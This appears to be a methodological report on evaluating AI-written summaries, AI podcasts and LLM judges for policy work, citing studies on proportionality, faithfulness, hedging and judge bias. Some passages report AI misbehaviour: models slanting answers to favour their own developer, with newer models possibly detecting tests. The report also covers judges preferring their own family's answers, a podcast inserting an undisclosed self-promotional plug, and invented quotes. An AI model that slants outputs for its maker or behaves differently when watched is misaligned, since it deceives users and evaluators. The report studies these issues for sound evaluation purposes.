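A model that condenses 1,000 opinions into a page will unavoidably underrepresent some rare ones. This becomes a distortion if a view's share of the summary falls well below its share of the source. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested for this with sets of 30 political tweets or 8 product reviews. A third of the sets were evenly split between two sides, and the rest were split 75–25 in either direction. By this standard, the fairest summary of a 75–25 set is also split 75–25.

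Huang and colleagues also asked models to count how many texts took each side before summarizing them. On a measure of mismatch where lower is better, this improved GPT-4o-mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3 but worsened Llama 3 8B's from 28.0 to 33.9. The instruction is worth testing, but it does not reliably help.

Counting how many people take each side makes sense for tweets and reviews, but it works less well for a hearing, because a committee may invite one witness from each side regardless of how many experts agree with them. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists reject a claim, and the hearing has one witness for it and one against. A summary that gives both equal space is faithful to the hearing, but a reader might conclude that the field is evenly divided.

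If a witness mentioned the 95 specialists, the digest should keep the figure even if other details have to go. If nobody mentioned them, adding the figure would make the digest unfaithful, but staff can put it in a separate note with its own source.

Strict proportionality has the opposite problem. A view that takes up 10% of the source would get 10 words in a 100-word digest, which is rarely enough for a forecast and the reason behind it. A sensible rule is to reserve space for each side's conclusion and main reason first, then divide the rest in proportion to the source. Evaluators should set these targets before seeing any digests. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose a standard that makes a favored product look fair.

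### Do models slant summaries of arguments about AI?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether models slant summaries of arguments about AI risk or AI regulation. The closest evidence concerns how models discuss their own developers. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored the answers for tone, content and whether they left out damaging information.

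Finke and Casper then estimated how much more favorably each company's models treated stories about that company, adjusting for differences among the models, stories, prompts and judges. A score of 1 would mean a model was entirely favorable to its own developer and entirely unfavorable to other developers.

| Developer | Favoritism toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
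| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No significant effect |

Only 2 of the 25 prompts asked for a summary, and the results combine all 25. Other prompts asked whether to boycott the company, whether its chief executive should leave, or whether governments should regulate it more. A model could show favoritism when giving such advice and still summarize the story fairly. Part of the effect may also come from models doubting that a story is genuine. A keyword search found signs of such doubt in 22% of Anthropic's models' answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies.

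For each of the four companies with a significant effect, the newest model showed the least favoritism. This could be real progress, but Finke and Casper note that newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested.

Amayuelas and colleagues had models write passages for and against positions on 14 topics, including AI regulation, and another model judged whether the two sides got equally good help. It rated more than 82% of the pairs on AI regulation as even-handed. Across all 14 topics, when a pair was uneven, the passage in favor was usually better. But the models came up with these arguments themselves, whereas a summarizer has to follow someone else's.

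Studies of models' opinions or advice are a poor way to fill this gap. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%. That doesn't show how the same models would summarize a critic of AI. Experiments on whether a model's beliefs affect its summaries have had mixed results, so a model that favors regulation when asked might still report an opponent's case accurately.

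An office can run the missing test itself. The office needs pairs of documents for and against a proposal such as licensing, models from at least two developers, and the swaps described above. If the documents discuss an AI company, the office should also swap the company's name with a competitor's.

### Framing in the blackout digest

In the original 22-word digest, Expert B's side gets only the closing words, "though some disagree".

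| Measure | In the exchange | In the digest |
|---|---|---|
| Expert B's share of the words | 22 of 51 (43%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| Expert B's share of the reasons about licensing | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Words before Expert B's view appears | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| Verbs for Expert A's view | "puts", "thinks" | "warn" |
| Verbs for Expert B's view | "puts", "thinks" | "disagree" |
| Tone toward licensing | Mixed | Favorable |

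The summary favors Expert A on every measure. Expert A also spoke first, so only a swap test could show whether the model favored licensing or the first speaker.

The word limit is not to blame, since 22 words are enough for both sides' reasons:

> "Expert A: 10–20% five-year blackout risk; licensing probably helps. Expert B: under 2%; operators can isolate systems; licensing might slow defenders more."

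Expert B now has 13 of the digest's 22 words (59%), compared with 43% of the exchange, so the digest leans toward Expert B by word count. Counting reasons is a better measure, because each side keeps both of its reasons and Expert B's take longer to state. The digest still omits that the attack would be AI-assisted, that the blackout would be regional, and that both experts call the evidence thin.

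## AI-generated podcasts and summaries of spoken argument

An official on a long commute may prefer to listen to a summary. In September 2024, Google added Audio Overview to NotebookLM, its AI tool for working with uploaded documents. The feature turns the documents into a conversation between two synthetic voices. The script can distort an argument in all the ways a written summary can, and it also has to include dialogue between the two hosts.

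### From document to conversation

A study by Google researchers and colleagues describes one way to make such a podcast. Do, Bin Shafqat and colleagues (2024), in *PAIGE*, turned textbook chapters into podcasts in five steps:

1. A language model writes a description of the show, including the personas of a host and an expert.
2. It drafts an outline from the description and the chapter.
3. It writes the full script, checks it against the chapter, and revises it until it detects no more errors.
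4. A program removes brackets and stray punctuation that would confuse a voice model.
5. A text-to-speech model reads the script in a male and a female voice.

The third step depends on the model's ability to detect errors. If the model doesn't detect that "probably" is missing, the audio will contain the mistake.

NotebookLM appears to follow a template too. Rettberg (2025), in *AI-generated podcasts*, generated 20 podcasts from a blank page. In one, the hosts read out what seem to be hidden instructions, such as to include "one specific detail or quote that the listener will find memorable or surprising". In another, a host quoted a sentence about a "conduit" that must stay hidden, which Rettberg could not find anywhere.

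A blank page is an extreme test, since a real report gives the model plenty to quote. But an instruction to find something surprising could still affect a policy podcast. In the blackout exchange, the instruction would lead the model to favor Expert A's figure of 10 to 20% over both experts' remark that the public evidence is thin.

### What the format adds

Rettberg found that NotebookLM's two hosts spoke for almost exactly the same amount of time across 20 podcasts and switched fairly randomly between asking and explaining. They kept interrupting each other with words such as "right" and "exactly". They were enthusiastic about everything and never objected to a claim in the source.

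The two-host podcast format is awkward for a contested argument because two voices sound like two points of view. Either host may explain either expert's case, so listeners can't tell from the voice whose view they are hearing. When one host says "exactly" after a disputed claim, it can also sound like a second opinion in the claim's favor. The hosts often say "I think, you know", which adds uncertainty that may have nothing to do with the experts' own, so an evaluator shouldn't count it as a hedge preserved from the source.

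The hosts also fill gaps with outside knowledge. Rettberg uploaded papers from a faculty board meeting at a Norwegian public university, and the hosts said that student fees were its largest source of income. Norwegian public universities charge European students no tuition and get most of their money from the government. An American listener would have no reason to doubt the claim, because it is true of many American universities. Staff who use such a podcast to follow a policy debate in another country could easily pick up the same kind of error.

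Claims are harder to check in audio than in text. NotebookLM's written answers come with citations and quotes, according to Google's launch announcement, *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources* (Wang, 2024). *Voices of Authority* (2026), a study of trust in podcasts, points out that podcasts have no references in the running text, so listeners can't easily judge the evidence as they go. Google's announcement did warn that NotebookLM's AI hosts "sometimes introduce inaccuracies".

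### How well sources support the scripts

Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) ran the largest test of these scripts in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*. They collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 each from academic, legal, financial, medical and policy sources. The policy documents were US government reports. Five models turned the documents into scripts in which a host asks questions and an expert answers.

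GPT-4o then scored every turn, meaning one host's words before the other speaks, from 1 to 5. The instructions that Dutta and colleagues gave to human annotators explain the scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The source explicitly supports every claim and question |
| 4 | The source supports the main claims, with only very minor inferences |
| 3 | Some connection to the source, but with unsupported claims or examples |
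| 2 | Related to the source, but with several significant unsupported claims |
| 1 | Contradicts the source or has nothing to do with it |

A script's score is the average over its turns. If a script has m turns and turn j gets the score rⱼ, the script's score is

f = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) ÷ m

GPT-4o's own scripts had the highest average score, 3.89, followed by Qwen2.5-32B's at 3.75. Averaged over all five models, policy documents scored highest of any domain (4.05) and academic papers lowest (3.38). Dutta and colleagues suggest that a model's prior knowledge of a domain affects how closely it keeps to the document.

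The policy result is encouraging, but government reports often explain a program or its finances rather than argue for one side of a dispute. An average can also hide a serious error. If 19 turns score 5 and the twentieth reverses an expert's position and scores 1, the script still averages 4.8. Because contradictions and irrelevant remarks share the lowest score, harmless banter could lower a script's average as much as that reversal.

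The strict rule about outside facts applies here too. For example, NotebookLM made a podcast from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, and the hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. The turn counts as unfaithful because the paper predates ChatGPT, even though the claim is true. Some of the low scores for academic papers may come from useful background of this kind.

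GPT-4o graded its own work, which might have inflated its score. To check, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B grade scripts by both models, and it also scored GPT-4o's higher. Ten student annotators then rated 328 turns from 30 documents. Their ratings agreed fairly well (0.69, where 1 is perfect), and GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.63 with them. For policy documents the correlation was 0.68, the highest of the five domains. The best older automatic measure, which counts shared words, had an average correlation of 0.43 with the students' ratings.

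The models differed much more in coverage than in faithfulness. GPT-4o rated its own scripts 4.81 out of 5 for coverage. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 2.75, although its faithfulness was similar to that of the larger Qwen models.

All five models date from 2024, and current models may do better.

### Catching and rewriting unsupported turns

Dutta and colleagues also tried to fix the errors with a method they call *catch-n-repair*. It has a detector that flags unfaithful turns and a prompt that has them rewritten:

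1. To get examples of errors, the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to write scripts with plausible details from outside the documents. The same model scored each turn, and turns below 4 counted as unfaithful. This gave 17,561 faithful and 9,436 unfaithful turns.
2. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to tell the two apart.
3. While another model writes a new script, the detector checks each turn as soon as it is finished.
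4. If it flags a turn, the writing model must rewrite it using only facts stated in the document, while keeping the conversation natural.
5. The next turn follows from the corrected one, so an invented detail is less likely to spread through the rest of the script.

The researchers tested this on 20 new documents from the same five domains and 20 from unrelated domains, such as exam evaluations and business practices. The table shows the results for GPT-4o's scripts.

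| Score out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, same domains | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Faithfulness, other domains | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Coverage, same domains | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Coverage, other domains | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Across all the models, faithfulness rose by about 5% in the same domains and 10% in the others. It also rose when Qwen2.5-72B was the judge. But only four test documents were about policy, so the gain for policy podcasts is uncertain.

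The detector is the weak point, with an F1 score of 67.3% for unfaithful turns. F1 combines the share of flagged turns that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful turns that were flagged. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B determined which turns counted as unfaithful, so the score measures agreement with that model. The detector also learned from scripts with deliberately added facts, so it may be worse at detecting a dropped "probably". Rewriting a turn won't restore an expert whom the script never mentioned, though it can remove an invented claim.

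### What authors found in podcasts of research papers

Experts who know a paper well can catch errors that a general listener would miss. Ian Flynn and Sean Peters used NotebookLM to make podcasts from three papers about volcanoes on Mars: a 5-page letter, a 29-page research paper and a 23-page review. According to Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher*, in their 2025 study they praised the plain language and most of the analogies but found errors in all three podcasts, always at the end. In the first, the hosts moved from discussing the discovery of a volcanic feature to discussing liquid water and possible life on Mars, neither of which was in the paper's conclusions.

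Three podcasts are too few to show that errors usually come at the end. But the pattern is plausible, because Rettberg found that the hosts tend to finish with open questions and encouragement to stay curious. A podcast about attacks on the electricity grid might end with speculation about hospitals or elections. An evaluator who samples only the first few minutes could miss that speculation.

In a slightly larger test described by the European Society of Cardiology (2025), researchers made NotebookLM podcasts from 10 articles in a nursing journal and sent them to the articles' authors without saying that AI had made them. Most authors found the podcasts reliable, and five were surprised to learn that the hosts weren't human. But some complained about inaccuracies, missing context, and hype such as "amazing" and "groundbreaking". The journal's editor-in-chief led the study, which was partly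 about whether journals could use the technology, so an independent test would be useful.

The choice of tool also matters. In WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works*, a law librarian compares two podcasts of an article she wrote about measuring the impact of legal scholarship. The version by Academia.edu, a commercial site for sharing research, missed most of the main themes. It also inserted "a little plug" for Academia.edu and introduced the host as the company's chief executive without telling listeners that AI had made the podcast. NotebookLM's version covered all the main themes.

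Her result is consistent with Flynn and Peters's, since a podcast can cover every theme and still get details wrong. The advertisement is more worrying for policy work, because a company that sells both AI models and podcasts could, deliberately or not, produce hosts that favor its interests in a debate about regulating AI.

### The Washington Post's personalized podcasts

In December 2025, The Washington Post launched an AI tool that makes customizable podcasts from its news stories. Within 48 hours, staff had found mispronunciations and misattributed or invented quotes, as Tani (2025) reported in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*. Some podcasts also presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position. This error would be especially harmful in a policy digest, because it would present one side's argument as the conclusion of a trusted institution.

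The Post had known about the problems. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests. The internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompt probably wouldn't help much. The product team still recommended launching the tool, labeled as a work in progress that could make errors. A Post spokesperson said the product was still in beta.

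Those failure rates count scripts that testers judged unfit to publish, rather than errors. Testers were told to fail a script if in doubt, so one awkward sentence might have been enough. The reporting relies on an internal document and unnamed staff, and doesn't include scripts that outsiders could score. Still, it is rare evidence from a newsroom that applied its normal standards to AI podcasts, and most of the scripts did not meet them.

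### Do people learn less by listening?

Three experiments compared AI podcasts with reading. All of them tested students or junior doctors.

| Study | Participants | After listening | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues, US government chapter | 60 students | 6.1 out of 10, or 6.7 with a personalized podcast | 7.2 out of 10 |
| Mifsud, heart disease prevention | 106 nursing students | 85 out of 100 | 81 out of 100 |
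| Hanson and colleagues, medical papers | 28 resident doctors | 4.2 out of 5 | 3.9 out of 5 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the study by Do and colleagues, the result depended on the subject. Podcasts personalized with examples from each student's field of study and hobbies clearly outperformed the textbook in philosophy. In the government chapter, some students found such examples irrelevant or distracting. Students enjoyed the podcasts more than the textbook, but enjoyment did not predict their test scores.

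*A Randomised Educational Study Comparing Reading and Podcast-Based Learning* (Mifsud, 2026) gives the fairest comparison of listening with reading. NotebookLM generated the podcast from existing written material, with instructions not to add facts or examples, and an academic checked it for accuracy. The result therefore suggests that people can learn about as much from an accurate podcast as from a text, but it provides little evidence about podcasts that nobody has checked.

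*AI-Generated Interactive Podcast vs Traditional Reading for Journal Club Preparation* (Hanson, Gabor and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to what a policy office might do. The doctors either read a paper in full or used a NotebookLM podcast and a written briefing. They rated their understanding of the paper's limitations and biases at 3.4 out of 5 after reading and 3.1 after using NotebookLM. That difference could be due to chance, but readers of a contested argument most need to know its limitations, so a larger study should test their understanding of these directly.

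No experiment covered here asked listeners which expert held which view or how sure each expert was. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles*, Stadler, Richters and colleagues (2025) expect podcasts to do worse than reading on complex articles, partly because listeners take in information at a fixed pace. They published this plan before they had results.

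Telling people a podcast is AI-made may not make them more careful. In *Voices of Authority*, 60 people heard the same AI-generated podcast. Those who knew AI had made it felt less need to check the facts than those who thought people had made it. The participants were highly educated and liked AI, which may also be true of many policy staff, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

### When the source is speech

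Staff also use models to condense hearings, panels and interviews. The first risk is an inaccurate transcript. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, a test of NotebookLM, found that overlapping speech and changes of speaker often contributed to errors. If the transcript attributes a witness's objection to the wrong person, even a faithful summary will repeat the mistake.

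The second risk is that the summary makes speech sound more polished than it was. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, studied 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. One of the researchers had labeled 64 of them fake, meaning false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers, and 10 real. A language model then had to classify each video from its title, its description and one of four versions of the transcript:

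| Version of the transcript | Fake videos mistaken for real | Real videos mistaken for fake |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1 of 64 | 6 of 10 |
| Medical sentences picked out by a model | 9 of 64 | 4 of 10 |
| Passages retrieved by a search program | 14 of 64 | 3 of 10 |
| Summary by a model | 32 of 64 | 2 of 10 |

When a classifier read model-written summaries of the videos, it labeled half of the fake ones as real. Its results on full transcripts are inflated because it labeled almost everything fake, including most of the real videos. But full transcripts also gave the best results on a measure that corrects for the uneven numbers of fake and real videos.

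Wake and colleagues counted two kinds of hedges in the summaries and the full transcripts: conversational ones, such as the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of", "I feel that" and "I wonder", and formal ones, such as "it is considered that" and "in some cases". The summaries had about 80% fewer conversational hedges per word than the transcripts, but a slightly higher rate of formal hedges. They also had fewer emotional words and a higher share of technical and institutional terms, so the summary of a rambling video could read like an official explanation.

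The summaries contained fewer hedges but also fewer words expressing certainty, so they did not simply sound more certain. The study doesn't show that the missing hedges caused the mistakes, because much else changed at the same time. The summarizer was a small model from 2024, and the reader was another model, so human readers might react differently.

Summaries of hearings are hard to evaluate because some spoken hedges are just habits. "It's, kind of, a licensing problem" probably loses nothing without "kind of", but "I wonder if licensing would help" should not become "licensing would help". When the speaker confirms the claim list, the evaluator can ask which hedges were meant, and can then measure certainty distortion without penalizing a summary for tidying up speech.

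### A scoring sheet for audio

Suppose one host of a podcast about the blackout exchange asks whether AI could turn off the lights where you live. The other replies that experts see a 10 to 20% chance of an AI-assisted regional blackout within five years. The first host says, "Like in Ukraine in 2015, when hackers cut the power." The second says, "Exactly, and licensing advanced models would probably lower the risk." The first adds that operators can isolate their control systems. The second replies, "Right, so everyone agrees on what to do."

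| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported turns | Turns that say something the source doesn't support ÷ turns that make a claim | 3 of 5 |
| Added examples | Examples, comparisons and anecdotes that are not in the source | 1 (Ukraine) |
| False agreement | Disputes that the script presents as settled ÷ disputes it touches on | 2 of 2 |
| Lost attribution | Source claims with no holder or the wrong one ÷ source claims in the script | 3 of 3 |
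| Coverage | Listed source claims conveyed with the right certainty, whoever is said to hold them ÷ all listed claims | 2 of 5 |

The opening question makes no claim, so it doesn't count as a turn in the first row. The three unsupported turns are the estimate credited to "experts" in general, the Ukraine example, and the conclusion that everyone agrees. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some errors twice. A useful analogy and a misleading one both count as added examples, and the evaluator should note which is which.

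False agreement needs its own row because it can occur even when every individual turn is accurate. Even without the last sentence, a listener would hear Expert B's point about control systems as adding to Expert A's case, although Expert B offered it as a reason to think the risk is low.

The evaluator should generate several podcasts from each document, since the scripts vary, and note whether each error falls in the first, middle or last third. It is best to work from the script if the tool provides one, because the automatic transcription service Rettberg used couldn't tell NotebookLM's two hosts apart. Someone should also listen to the audio, because a sarcastic "right" and a sincere one look the same on paper. Dutta and colleagues scored only text, so their results don't cover errors conveyed by tone of voice.

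## Testing the scorers

Most of the measures so far rely on an LLM judge, whose mistakes can make a digest look better or worse than it is. An evaluator can find out how often this happens by giving the judge digests with known errors and comparing its verdicts with people's.

### Planting errors

The simplest test is to put errors into sound digests on purpose and count how many the judge catches. The judge should receive only the source and the digest, with no hint that anyone has changed anything. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source passages, sorts the results into four groups:

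| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the planted error | Caught | Missed |
| Doesn't contain it | False alarm, or a different real error | Correct pass |

Two rates summarize the table:

- **Sensitivity** = faulty digests the judge flags ÷ all faulty digests
- **Specificity** = sound digests the judge passes ÷ all sound digests

Someone should check the apparent false alarms by hand, because a digest may contain an error that nobody planted.

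The test should also include harmless changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes some answers longer or shorter without changing their quality, to see whether the verdict moves. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) plants errors of increasing severity, which shows whether a judge can rank errors as well as detect them. For Expert A's claim that licensing would probably lower the risk, a graded set might look like this:

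| Digest | What changed |
|---|---|
| "Expert A says licensing is likely to reduce the risk" | Only the wording |
| "Expert A says licensing would very likely lower the risk" | One step more certain |
| "Expert A says licensing would lower the risk" | No hedge |
| "Experts agree that licensing would lower the risk" | No hedge, and a false consensus |

Judges can do badly on such tests. *Can We Trust the Judges?* cites a 2024 benchmark in which they missed more than half of the planted drops in quality on average. They can also miss unplanted errors. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines AI systems that turn hearsay into fact when they save notes for later use. An LLM judge missed 14 of the 20 real notes that a person had flagged as misleading. In its explanations, the judge wrote that the notes preserved the "core fact", so it was checking whether the claim survived and ignoring how certain the claim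 was. It did better when the source had an obvious marker such as "rumor has it". A larger model narrowed but didn't close the gap, though a different prompt might help.

Planted errors are often more obvious than the ones models make, so the share a judge catches may overstate how well it detects real errors. The evaluator also needs to test the judge on real summaries that people have labeled.

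### Agreement with human raters

Raw agreement can be misleading when most digests are sound. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90% of digests. Even if both chose at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the person and the judge agree on 88% of digests and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

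Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters, even if some of them skip items. It compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

On an ordered scale, alpha can give less weight to a disagreement between "slightly more certain" and "clearly more certain" than to one between "less certain" and "more certain". Belem and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25 for agreement on certainty, which means their annotators disagreed three-quarters as much as they would have by chance.

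Such low agreement limits any certainty score. If two careful readers disagree about whether a rewrite sounds more certain, no judge can match both of them, and a judge that differs from one reader hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Averaging many raters gives a steadier target. If one rater has a reliability of 0.25, the standard Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of k raters at

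0.25k ÷ (1 + 0.25(k − 1))

For nine raters, that is 0.75. But the average describes a typical reader, and the official who reads the digest may not be typical. So an evaluator should report how much the raters differed, and shouldn't choose between two products based on a small gap in their certainty scores.

People and judges probably agree more easily on narrow questions. For *Averaging Bias*, one annotator labeled 492 summary sentences as faithful, unfaithful or unclear. The best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst on up to 29%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked the broader question of which of two chatbot answers was better. Their two annotators gave the same verdict on 266 of 400 pairs, a kappa of 0.48. Even on those 266, the judges matched the human verdict only 57% of the time,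 while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42% of the time. It is therefore better to have people label individual claims than whole digests.

### Order, length and the judge's developer

When a judge compares two summaries, the result can depend on which one comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the winner in 24 to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favored whichever summary was next to the article.

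Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two items reversed the verdict in 55% of pairs, and in 79% for one judge. Choosing at random would reverse only half, so the order was influencing these judges' verdicts.

Zarei and colleagues let the judge call a pair of summaries equal and had it assess them on separate criteria before deciding. These changes reduced the disagreement between its verdicts on the same pair shown in different orders by 44 to 65%. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so its verdicts still need to be compared with people's.

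Length also affects which summary wins. In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but only 57% after the researchers brought all the summaries close to the same target length. Asking the models for a word count was not enough. As few as 7% of one model's first drafts came within 10% of the target, so a program had to count the words and send back drafts that were too long or too short.

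*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that all but one of the judges tested increasingly preferred model-written summaries over human-written ones as the two shared fewer words. If an office uses such a judge to compare digests written by staff and by a model, the judge might rank a staff digest lower just because it doesn't read like the model's.

Judges may also favor models from their own developer, but this is easy to mismeasure. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers by 16 percentage points more than it supported other models' answers. Much of that gap arose because Qwen's answers were better. The fairer comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge:

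**Family preference** = support from the judge in the same family − average support from the other judges

Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi, a weaker model, seemed to have no bias on the first measure but favored its own answers by the same 7.6 points on the second. All four model families favored their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. These were older open models answering general questions, so the size of the effect may differ for digests.

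The bias does not always favor the judge's own developer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favored their own answers, 9 were biased against them, and 3 were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, overrated its own work in both *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*.

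An office testing digests from OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore use a Google model as the judge, then repeat part of the test with a judge from a fourth developer. In the study that scored podcast scripts, a Qwen model similarly regraded GPT-4o's work. If the two judges rank the products differently, people should decide the ranking.

### Bias against hedged text

A judge that scores hedging must not penalize an answer merely for containing a hedge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. They took answers that people had marked right or wrong and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", which don't change whether an answer is correct. The judges had a reference answer to check against. The table shows how often the judges accepted 844 correct answers by GPT-4.

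| Judge | No hedge | Hedge added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |

The drop was smaller on another chatbot's correct answers, at 6.6 points for GPT-4o. Human raters hardly changed their verdicts. They judged 87.3% of the unhedged answers correctly and 87.0% of the hedged ones.

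In another EMBER test, Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It chose the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them.

In an evaluation of hedging, this bias would reward the very error that the evaluator wants to catch:

| | Digest says "probably" | Digest has no hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Source says "probably" | Faithful, but a biased judge may fail it | Overstated, but a biased judge may pass it |
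| Source has no hedge | Adds doubt, and a biased judge fails it | Faithful, and a biased judge passes it |

The biased judge scores the whole bottom row correctly, so a test that uses only unhedged sources wouldn't reveal the bias. An office that used this judge to choose between prompts could pick the one that removes the most hedges.

EMBER's judges date from 2024 or earlier, and its hedges express the writer's doubt, whereas a hedge in a digest usually reports an expert's. Newer judges may have the opposite bias, since the AI reviewers in the 2026 study of defensive writing scored papers lower when researchers removed qualifications. An evaluator should therefore test the chosen judge on all four combinations in the table.

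### Breaking the judgment into questions

A judge asked only whether a summary is faithful may concentrate on the main facts, as the one in *FACTWASH* did. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, instead had a model write 30 questions about summaries, in five groups of six. The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10, and a program averages the scores in each group. A small model trained on human labels for English summaries then turns the five averages into a verdict. One group covers certainty, and its six questions ask, in short, whether the summary:

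- presents a tentative claim as certain
- adds confidence or precision with words such as "proves" or "exactly"
- keeps the size and wording of probabilities
- drops hedges such as "may"
- keeps claims attached to the people or studies behind them, without implying a wider consensus
- turns a hypothesis into an established fact

Sheth and colleagues tested the method on BBC news summaries in eight languages other than English. With their main judge, the method reached an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for a single direct question and 72.0% for the best rival method. Most of the gain remained when the judge, rather than the trained model, combined its answers into a verdict (74.3%). Asking about one group at a time worked better than asking everything at once.

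The human labels were for overall faithfulness, so these results don't show how well the six certainty questions detect changes in certainty. Four of the questions cover only overstatement, and none is directly about whether the summary added doubt that isn't in the source. An evaluator should add a question about that. It would also help to reword the questions so that a high score always means a better summary, because a "yes" is good for some questions and bad for others.

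Standard automatic metrics are not a safe alternative to LLM judges. In *Efficient Scientific Summarization Through Frontier LLM Distillation* (2026), NSPDI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes training smaller models to summarize scientific papers the way Claude Opus 4.6 does. Several widely used metrics misleadingly gave higher scores to summaries that copied the text than to summaries that synthesized it better. The institute concludes that high-stakes analysis still needs human review. Copying does keep an expert's hedges, but a metric that rewards copying doesn't measure whether the summary copied the sentences that mattered.

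### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once people have measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator can correct its results. The judge flags some faulty digests and, by mistake, some sound ones, so

flagged share = true error rate × sensitivity + (1 − true error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to LLM judges:

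true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of digests, catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound digests. Its specificity is 0.90, and the estimated true rate is

(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 29%

Of 1,000 digests, about 286 would be faulty. The judge would catch 229 of them, miss 57, and wrongly flag 71 sound digests. The corrected rate is close to the raw 30% only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel.

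If the judge catches only half the errors, the estimate changes to

(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 50%

The judge flags the same number of digests in both cases, but the estimated number of faulty digests rises from 286 to 500. An evaluator who measured sensitivity only on obvious planted errors could easily report that 29% of digests were faulty when the true figure was 50%.

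Raw results can also make products look more similar than they are. The first judge would flag 13.5% of digests from a product with errors in 5% of its digests, and 52% from a product with errors in 60%.

The corrected figure needs a margin of error, because people can label only a sample. Suppose each judge scores 1,000 digests, and people have labeled a separate set of 100 faulty and 100 sound ones. The variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues gives 95% confidence intervals of about 21 to 36% for the first judge and 34 to 66% for the second.

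Before relying on a correction, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell faulty summaries from sound ones. The first judge's J is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4. When J is small, a slight error in the human sample changes the corrected result a lot.

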